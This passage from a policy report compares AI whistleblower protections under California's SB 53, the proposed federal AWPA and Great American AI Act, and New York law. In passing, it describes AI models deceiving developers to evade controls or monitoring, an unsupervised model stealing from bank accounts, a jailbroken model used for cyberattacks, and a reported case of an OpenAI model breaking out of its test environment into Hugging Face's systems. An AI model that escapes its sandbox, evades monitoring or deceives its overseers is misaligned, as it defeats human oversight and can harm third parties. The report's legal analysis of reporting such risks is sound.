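- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. A fall in share value doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold.

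The whistleblower sections apply to any "foundation model" a frontier developer works on, meaning a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set, not only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. So once a company has trained one model above that threshold, its covered employees can warn about its smaller models too. The threshold may still miss capable models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. The act does not cover a company that never starts training a model above the threshold, no matter how dangerous its models are.

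A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death, injury, or property damage or loss.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

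A slightly narrower version of this list, in the Business and Professions Code, determines what companies must report. It includes the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. The law's definition of a critical safety incident determines which employees are covered and what the company has to report, but it doesn't limit what a covered employee may report. Only the fourth kind of incident in that definition can happen before anyone suffers harm, which has caused some confusion. In an investigation of the law's passage, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that employees get protection only if the problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. A table in the same article says, incorrectly, that the law gives no protection before harm occurs. Scott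 Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the outlet he thought the protection applied "before or after" the harm, and he was right about catastrophic risks. The law doesn't protect employees who report a serious but not catastrophic danger unless it involves a violation of law.

### How the companies' duties help employees

Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using models internally. If a framework promises tests for bioweapons capabilities before release and managers skip them, the company violates state law, and any employee may report it. Before SB 53, that promise would have been voluntary, and the employee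 might have had to argue that breaking it defrauded investors.

Wilson and colleagues found that employees had the least to report at companies that had promised nothing. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. But developers write their own frameworks, and if their promises are vague, employees may still have few clear violations to report.

Companies must also disclose information when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An employee who knows that a company left out a required summary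 can report that as a violation.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company missed a deadline can report both the failure and the incident. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that nearly all of these duties, except the one covering deception by a model, begin only after harm has occurred.

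The ban on false statements may be the most useful of these rules for insiders. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An evaluator who knows that a reassuring safety report contradicts the test results can now tell the Attorney General, and is protected for doing so.

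Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that misstates its tests of a model that can carry out cyberattacks. A report about the danger itself would probably not qualify under SB 53. The evaluators expect tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold, and the person who jailbreaks the model may well be directing the attack.

A report about the false statement is more likely to be protected. If the company is a large developer and lied about following its framework, the violation is clear. If it lied only about a danger too small to be a catastrophic risk, the employee must again argue ordinary fraud under section 1102.5.

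### The internal channel, contracts and notices

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The employee only has to believe in good faith that what they report indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the transparency rules. Each month the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

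The quarterly reports make it harder for a chief executive or a board to claim later that nobody told them. The monthly updates help the employee decide whether to keep waiting or take the concern to the authorities, for example if three updates in a row show no progress.

Anonymity may be hard to maintain. If only a small safety team can use the channel, a company could often work out who wrote a detailed report, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the act doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying. The act also doesn't say who should run the channel, so a company could assign it to in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the person reporting.

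Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Older law requires officials to keep a caller's name confidential during the initial review, though SB 53 itself does not, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 improves on section 1102.5, which names only rules, regulations and policies, by also covering contracts. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, or enter into one that prevents a covered employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5. An NDA that barred a safety evaluator from taking test results to the Attorney General would therefore be illegal if the results gave reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger or a violation.

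The ban would not have solved every problem that came to light in 2024. A company can still ask departing staff never to criticise it in public, because SB 53 only protects reports to the authorities and within the company. The act also doesn't mention vested equity. A court might well decide that taking away an employee's shares because of a report is retaliation, but an employee whose savings are mostly in those shares would probably prefer an explicit ban.

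Companies must inform covered employees of these rights. They can either post a notice in every workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it. A company that sends individual notices has to decide whom it considers covered. Its decision wouldn't bind a court, but an employee who had received a notice would find it much easier to show that they were covered.

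### What an employee can win

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, most of the burden of proof falls on the company, following the model that the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their attorney's fees.

The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and when considering a temporary order, it must take into account the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. An injunction could matter more than the verdict, because a safety researcher who loses access to a company's systems for two years will know little about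 its latest models by the time the court rules.

The act is less clear about what damages an employee can recover. In Luskin (2025), *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy criticises the act for not specifying back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, which are typical in whistleblower law. The act also sets no filing deadline and lets companies require employees to take disputes to private arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI, however, holds that the existing Labor Code remedies apply and entitle the employee to damages. The act's text gives this view some support, because under it the act's remedies add to those available under other state laws.

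Few dispute that the state's own penalty for retaliation is weak. SB 53 left the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, the amount already in section 1102.5. That is 0.002 percent of the minimum annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, 100 times as much, for failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The prospect of losing a lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does.

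### Cases at the edge of the law

The act requires a catastrophic risk to involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an accident that kills 49 wouldn't count if no one else is seriously injured. No evaluator can forecast casualties that precisely, and a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the toll could pass 50. But the Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will still deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI system is so hard to calculate. A cautious employee who can imagine anything from five deaths to 500 may decide that the risk of falling short of the threshold is too high.

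The requirement of a single incident excludes other dangers. Suppose a model running without supervision steals small sums from millions of bank accounts over a year, taking more than $1 billion in all. Theft by an unsupervised model is on the list of causes, and the total is large enough, but the company could argue that each theft was a separate incident. The act doesn't define "incident", so the employee's argument that the whole campaign was one incident would be untested. That argument would be weaker still if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in unrelated ways and at different times.

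If a criminal uses a model to attack hospital networks and directs it throughout, the attack has meaningful human oversight and so isn't on the act's list, even if 200 patients die. A terrorist's use of the same model to make a biological weapon is on the list, because for such weapons the act counts expert-level help to a human. It is hard to see a safety reason for treating the two so differently. The cyberattack would fit the act more easily if the criminal only named a target and left the model to do the rest.

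A contractor who tests models for a frontier developer has no protection under either tier. The developer can end the contract over a report to the Attorney General, and can prohibit such reports in an NDA. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. That argument wouldn't help staff of an independent evaluation organisation who work with several developers.

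An employee can use SB 53's internal channel properly and still lose their job. The channel requires only good faith, so a covered employee who suspects a problem with a model but has little evidence can report it. If the company identifies and fires them, however, the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Early suspicions often lack that support, since the person who notices something odd in a training run may need colleagues to investigate before anyone has reasonable cause. SB 53 gives the least protection at that stage.

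### How the bill changed

Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, also protected whistleblowers, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, said whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense" when a company puts profit or growth before the public, and argued that most government bodies could not evaluate AI models without insiders' help. The committee had received no timely opposition to the bill.

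Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the experts had reported, and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The table compares the final act with the draft the California Legislature published in March 2025.

| | March 2025 draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
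| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Company misconduct it covers | False or misleading statements about the risk | Any violation of the transparency rules |
| What companies may not use to silence staff | Rules, regulations and policies | Rules, regulations, policies and contracts |
| Who must run an internal channel | All developers under the bill | Large frontier developers |

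The final act is therefore stronger in some respects. It halves the required number of victims, adds kinds of violation that employees can report, and includes a rule on contracts that also helps them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which commented on an early draft, had urged a lower victim threshold, but lawmakers did not adopt its proposals to add a catch-all category of risk and protect disclosure to the public. The main loss is that fewer people can report under the act.

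In the summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors. Between 2 and 5 September, lawmakers limited the protection to employees in safety roles. The committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns, and noted that it left outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors without protection. In the same round, lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

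Nobody has said publicly who asked for the narrower definition. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener shortly after the bill passed, he said he couldn't recall the details, and his office later declined to name the people involved. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

### The dispute over the narrower law

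Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led AI safety group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the best public explanation for limiting who is protected. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. His argument would be a good one against protecting leaks to newspapers, which SB 53 does not do. It protects only reports within the company and to officials, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a dangerous model would not be giving the company's secrets to its competitors.

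Business groups wanted to leave whistleblower law as it was. In a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association objected to special rules for one industry. They said that existing law drew clear lines by protecting reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers often disagree about what is risky. Their worry about vagueness has some merit, but federal civil servants have long worked under a similar standard of danger that has no threshold of 50 victims. The groups also wrongly said that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That law covers only fraud and breaches of securities rules.

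Anthropic supported the bill. It wrote to lawmakers that the bill offered "clear whistleblower protections" and that companies voluntarily following good practice needed their competitors to do the same. Wiener called the protection for lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect warnings about safety hazards and also cover contractors. The protection was new for AI companies, but it was weaker than what workers in those industries already had.

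Some early supporters regretted the result. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy had backed the draft partly for its broad whistleblower provisions. Tracy Rosenberg, of the group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. She overstated the difficulty, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee without a lawyer could easily make the same mistake and stay quiet.

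The more fundamental criticism is that SB 53 relies on employees for information it could have required from companies. Abra Ganz, who leads research on whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and AIWI founder Karl Koch make this criticism in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, though they welcome the employees' new rights and call them unprecedented. They point out that a company that discovers a specific new danger in a model it has already released generally has no duty to report it until harm occurs. An employee who knows about the danger must then decide whether to risk their career by reporting it. Ganz and Koch consider outside evaluators best placed to oversee the models because evaluators don't face the same conflicting incentives, but a company can ignore an evaluator's warning and use an NDA to stop the evaluator from telling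 anyone else.

Ganz and Koch are right about the evaluators, and lawmakers could easily fix the problem by restoring the coverage of contractors that they removed in September 2025. They would not need to change the definition of a catastrophic risk or add any duty for companies. In November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update the law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of that year's session, reports that California has since passed two acts, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of AI audits and independent verification organisations. More outsiders may soon see how AI companies handle risk, but SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not include them.

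## What would the proposed federal laws add?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would forbid employers nationwide to punish people who report a serious danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It would cover contractors, and it has no threshold like SB 53's 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Its lead sponsors have also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, appears to protect fewer kinds of report and would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws for three years. None of the three proposals was law in August 2026.

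### What people could report

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a person could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation includes any violation of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. It also includes a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

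An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that dozens of colleagues can copy a new model's weights to a personal laptop could report this before any theft occurs, without naming a broken law or estimating the harm. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have to connect the weak security to a catastrophic risk or to a breach of the transparency rules.

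The danger standard would help in other cases SB 53 misses, such as Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model, whose cyberattacks would do too little damage to count. Under the AWPA, the evaluators would need good grounds to believe the danger was substantial and specific, and that the company's flimsy safeguards were not an appropriate response. This standard is borrowed from the law for federal civil servants, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

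The bill would also cover far more than frontier developers. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue and applies to practically any business that pays people for work, including hospitals and banks that use AI. An employee wouldn't need to know whether a model had passed 10^26 operations before deciding whether to report.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or deal with the problem. People who testify or help in an official investigation would be protected too. The bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

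An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected report, or otherwise discriminate against them in the terms of their employment or "post-employment". Covering post-employment matters because the industry pays people largely in shares. A company that barred a former employee from share sales because of a report would probably break this rule.

One weakness is that the bill protects only "lawful" acts and doesn't mention trade secrets. The existing federal immunity for disclosing a trade secret to an official applies only to suspected violations of law. If a tester reported a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that the report misused its trade secrets and so wasn't lawful. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would severely weaken the right to report a danger, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending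 the immunity to every report the bill protects.

### How a retaliation claim would work

Suppose a company fires a safety tester two weeks after the tester gives alarming results to a Senate committee. The tester would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, which would notify the company and anyone else accused in it. The department would follow the AIR21 procedures for aviation workers, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which give those workers 90 days to file. The AWPA sets no other deadline for this step, so the tester would be wise to assume the same limit applies.

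The burden of proof also comes from the aviation law. The tester has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The company then wins only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway. Emails about closing the tester's whole team, sent before the report, might be enough, but a bad performance review written the day after the report probably wouldn't be.

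If the Department of Labor has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the tester did not cause the delay in bad faith, the tester can sue in federal district court. Either side is entitled to a jury. The bill bars lawsuits more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the person learned or should have learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, take this to mean the later of the first two dates. The bill doesn't say so, but the ten-year limit would have no effect if the earlier date applied. These limits would not help a tester who missed the department's filing deadline, because the tester must file there before suing.

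A tester who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For someone who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years, the doubled pay would be $1.2 million before interest.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights. An NDA could not take away the tester's protection for going to the committee, and the company could not force the tester into private arbitration first, which SB 53 allows the company to do.

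### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The AWPA's text protects people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Supporters often describe it more broadly, as protecting anyone who reports such a danger. Gitau and colleagues know of no other federal whistleblower law that requires a failure to respond appropriately, and they want Congress to delete this condition. They argue that it would make the whistleblower establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts could take years to settle what the term means. Until then, a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any step, however cosmetic, that it had taken to address the danger.

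They somewhat overstate the burden. The bill protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so the person would need good grounds, but not proof, for thinking the response inadequate. Even good grounds can be hard to get, because a tester may know exactly what a model did without knowing what the executives have decided to do about it.

The condition is most harmful to early warnings. If a tester discovers a dangerous capability on Monday and calls a federal agency on Tuesday, the company has hardly had time to fail to address it, so the bill, read literally, might not protect the call. The government may need to know about the danger even if the company handles it well, since a competitor's next model could have the same capability.

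A 2026 case shows how the defence might work. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the risk and told the government. The AWPA would help, but OpenAI could have replied that the closed test environment was its response to the risk. Before the escape, the employee might have struggled to explain why that response was inadequate.

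The wording was probably deliberate. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025), a press release from the sponsors, describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers". Aiming the law at negligent companies and sparing those already dealing with a problem makes some sense, but a company that is handling a danger well has little to fear from an official learning about it. Without the failure-to-respond requirement, the bill would have the same standard that already applies to federal civil servants, which has three decades of case law behind it.

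### Proposals to strengthen the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the AWPA and want Congress to pass it, but they propose a long list of other amendments.

The first proposal would also protect employees who report violations of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who reports that a company has broken its SB 53 framework would get no federal protection unless the conduct also breaks federal law or involves a danger or security lapse. States have passed far more AI rules than Congress has, so the bill leaves out many of the violations an insider is likely to see. Gitau and colleagues admit that a federal law covering violations of state law would create legal complications, and they limit the proposal to state laws on AI.

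Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators. The AWPA would cover a freelance tester whom a developer pays directly. It would also stop an evaluation organisation from firing a staff member for reporting a developer, because the report doesn't have to be about the person's own employer. But it would not stop the developer from punishing the evaluator by cutting off access to its models. Their proposal would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, paid or not.

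The Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that gaps in coverage matter. The lawmakers who wrote it complained that the Department of Labor's narrow reading had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover such subsidiaries. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

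The bill's remedies don't mention equity. Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let a whistleblower recover vested equity, but courts disagree about unvested shares, and a court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay. This looks like the easiest of their proposals to defend, because it only makes the remedy match how these companies pay people.

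Foreign employees on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Under the proposed amendment, it would count as retaliation if an employer withdrew an employee's visa petition because of a report. If there were credible evidence of this, the employee would get permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Gitau and colleagues cite the POWER Act as a precedent, though it is also only a proposal.

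Other amendments are meant to deter companies. The AWPA would make an employer compensate the whistleblower but would impose no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the report concerned a substantial and specific danger. Any punishment within 90 days of a report would count as retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise.

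They would also ban contract terms that could discourage a protected report, following the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The AWPA stops a company from using an NDA to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it doesn't clearly prohibit the company from keeping the same language in its contracts and relying on employees not knowing the law. This is a serious omission given the exit agreements of 2024.

Finally, they want courts to be able to keep a whistleblower in the job while a case continues. The bill may already provide some of this protection, because the aviation procedures let the Department of Labor order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, before a full hearing.

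Their most contentious proposal would protect insiders who go public. The protection would apply if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The law already protects many disclosures to journalists by federal civil servants, so Gitau and colleagues aren't quite right to call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, but it would be a large step for private industry.

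### The case for a narrower bill

The argument for restraint is strongest for public disclosure. Many employees could reasonably expect retaliation, so the last exception might let them skip official channels from the start. The proposal excludes classified information, but a company's account of how its model helps someone make a pathogen may not be classified, and publishing it could help more people make one. A private report to an agency carries much less of that risk.

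Protecting evaluators could also reduce outside testing. Much of this testing is voluntary, and a developer that feared a lawsuit whenever it ended a partnership might let in fewer testers. That risk is a reason to make some testing compulsory, as the House draft would, rather than to leave evaluators unprotected. Until such a requirement is in place, Congress would have to weigh more protection against possibly less access.

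The proposed penalties could also discourage justified dismissals. The AWPA covers every industry that uses AI, so the threat of five years in prison would apply to a manager at a small clinic as well as to executives at OpenAI. A manager with good reasons to dismiss a poor employee might hesitate for 90 days after the employee filed a report. The law would let the employer rebut the presumption, but only after a dispute had begun.

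Adding large fines, prison terms and immigration rules would also give opponents more to attack in a bill that has moved slowly even without them. Deleting the words about an appropriate response and adding equity to the remedies would fix two of the bill's worst defects without extending it to new groups of people.

### The amendment to the defence bill

On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, filed amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2027. Congress passes a defence authorisation every year, so legislators often try to attach proposals that have stalled elsewhere. Many amendments compete for inclusion, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 500 filed that day. The Senate ordered this one "to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later but had not voted on it.

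The defence bill amendment mainly adds a route past the committee. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to the AWPA's and consider it the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also write that it strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies. But the AWPA, as introduced in May 2025, already covers current and former independent contractors, which is a real gain over SB 53, and already offers reinstatement and double back pay.

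### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on AI policy. Obernolte is also the lead sponsor of the AWPA in the House. The whistleblower section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of the AWPA, including its coverage of contractors, its list of recipients, its procedures and remedies, and its ban on forced arbitration. But it defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law, leaving out the AWPA's coverage of failures to respond to a danger and of security vulnerabilities.

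Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the AWPA as the "gold standard" for a federal law and calls it a serious defect that the draft protects only people who report a violation of federal law. State laws already protect those people in California, where most of the relevant employees live, so he thinks the draft would add little. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also mentions only violations of federal AI law.

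The draft's text is less clear than either account suggests. Besides reports of AI violations, it protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law. One of those paragraphs covers reports of a violation of any law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the draft incorporates those categories, an AI employee could report a danger without showing that the company had failed to respond to it, which would make the draft stronger than the AWPA in that respect.

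A court might not read it that way. The civil service law protects disclosures by federal employees and applicants, so a company could argue that its own staff cannot make a disclosure "under" it. The sponsors' summary would support that argument. An employee deciding whether to report a danger should not have to rely on this cross-reference. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the section, which would take only a plain sentence about dangers.

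Even a right to report only violations would cover more under this draft than under current federal law, because the draft creates new duties that companies could violate. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, follow them and hire licensed auditors. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents, which the draft defines more broadly than SB 53 does. The definition includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any loss of control, and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, whether or not anyone is hurt. If a company didn't report that a model had escaped its controls, an employee could report that failure as a violation of federal law, even if the model had done no damage.

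If a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days. This duty would suit an outside evaluator better than a right to sue after losing access.

Bullock also overstates slightly when he calls the whistleblower section redundant in California. Unlike section 1102.5, the draft would protect contractors, and it would add double back pay and a ban on forced arbitration. Bullock accepts that a flawed federal whistleblower law would be at least marginally better than none. He objects mainly to what the draft would do to state law.

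### What preemption would do to SB 53

The draft would preempt (override) some state laws by barring states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it, evaluating it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The ban would not apply to generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, or rules on activities at or after deployment. It would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

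Lawyers disagree about how far this would reach. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that it "could" displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock reports that a few commentators think it would displace only those three laws and future ones like them. He expects courts to go further, because they tend to look at what a state law does, not only how it is worded. In one case he cites, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

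On any of these readings, SB 53's transparency rules are at risk of being preempted. It is less clear whether its whistleblower sections are, and neither DLA Piper nor Bullock deals with them separately. California could argue that these sections regulate employment, since a company can stop retaliating without changing how it trains or tests a model. Bullock's test favours the state, since he expects a law to be preempted if it functions primarily to regulate development, or if companies can realistically comply only by changing their development practices. The companies would answer that the sections are not general laws, because they apply only to frontier developers, and that they exist to police how those companies build AI.

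If the companies won, a safety employee in California would lose SB 53's right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The federal law might replace that right, depending on the draft's reference to the civil service law. If California won, the employee would keep the right but might still lose the state transparency rules, which account for most of the violations that SB 53 lets people report. The new federal duties would fill much of that gap. Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive as a general law, and employees could use it to report breaches of the federal duties.

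The worst result for early warning would be several years of uncertainty about whether SB 53 still applied, because employees would have to decide whether to speak before a court had ruled. Congress could prevent this with one sentence preserving state whistleblower laws. The AWPA wouldn't create this uncertainty, because it contains no preemption clause and would leave SB 53 in place.

DLA Piper notes that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, as would its preemption of state laws. The whistleblower section has no expiry date. If Congress let the rest lapse, employees would keep the right to report federal violations but would have far fewer to report, and states could enforce their own laws again.

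### Where the proposals stand

The AWPA has support from both parties but has made little visible progress. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025. Later that year, 22 groups urged the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee to back it, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill in that committee.

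The House draft's sponsors published it for comment in June 2026 without having formally introduced it, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Bullock thinks the draft's framework for overseeing frontier AI is the best yet proposed, but would still oppose passing it without narrower preemption.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these proposals not enacted by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

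| | SB 53 | AWPA | Amendment 6115, as Sayidali and colleagues describe it | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known status | In force since January 2026 | In Senate committee, July 2026 | Proposed, no vote reported by August 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| People it protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | Same as AWPA |
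| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers, if the response is inadequate | Nearly identical to AWPA | Unclear |
| Violations of law | SB 53's transparency rules | Federal law related to AI | Nearly identical to AWPA | Federal law related to AI, including the draft's new duties |
| Security lapses | Only with a catastrophic risk or a violation | Yes, for state-of-the-art AI | Nearly identical to AWPA | Only with a violation, unless the civil service reference applies |
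| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Lost pay | No amount specified | Double, with interest | Nearly identical to AWPA | Double, with interest |
| Effect on state AI laws | None | No preemption clause | None described | Blocks laws on model development for three years |

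## What protection do New York, Illinois and the European Union give?

New York and Illinois already have much of what the AWPA would create. Their general employment laws protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, and neither law sets a minimum number of victims. New York's also covers contractors. European Union law protects more kinds of people than either state's law and sometimes protects them when they go to the press, but only if they report a breach of EU rules.

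### New York's general law

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law applies to any company, in any industry, with at least one employee. It protects current and former employees, and individuals who work for the business as independent contractors unless they are employers themselves (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). A freelance tester who pays an assistant might therefore lose the protection.

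The person must reasonably believe that the employer's activity, policy or practice violates a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Protection doesn't depend on the person's job, so an engineer who trains models and comes across a dangerous capability has the same rights as a member of the safety team. That is far from certain under SB 53. The person may also refuse to take part in the dangerous activity.

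Reports can go to a supervisor or to almost any public body in the United States, including Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators and the police. But before going to a public body, the person must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. They can skip this step in five situations:

- the danger is imminent and serious;
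- they reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the problem could endanger the welfare of a minor;
- they reasonably believe that someone would suffer physical harm as a result of the report;
- they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem.

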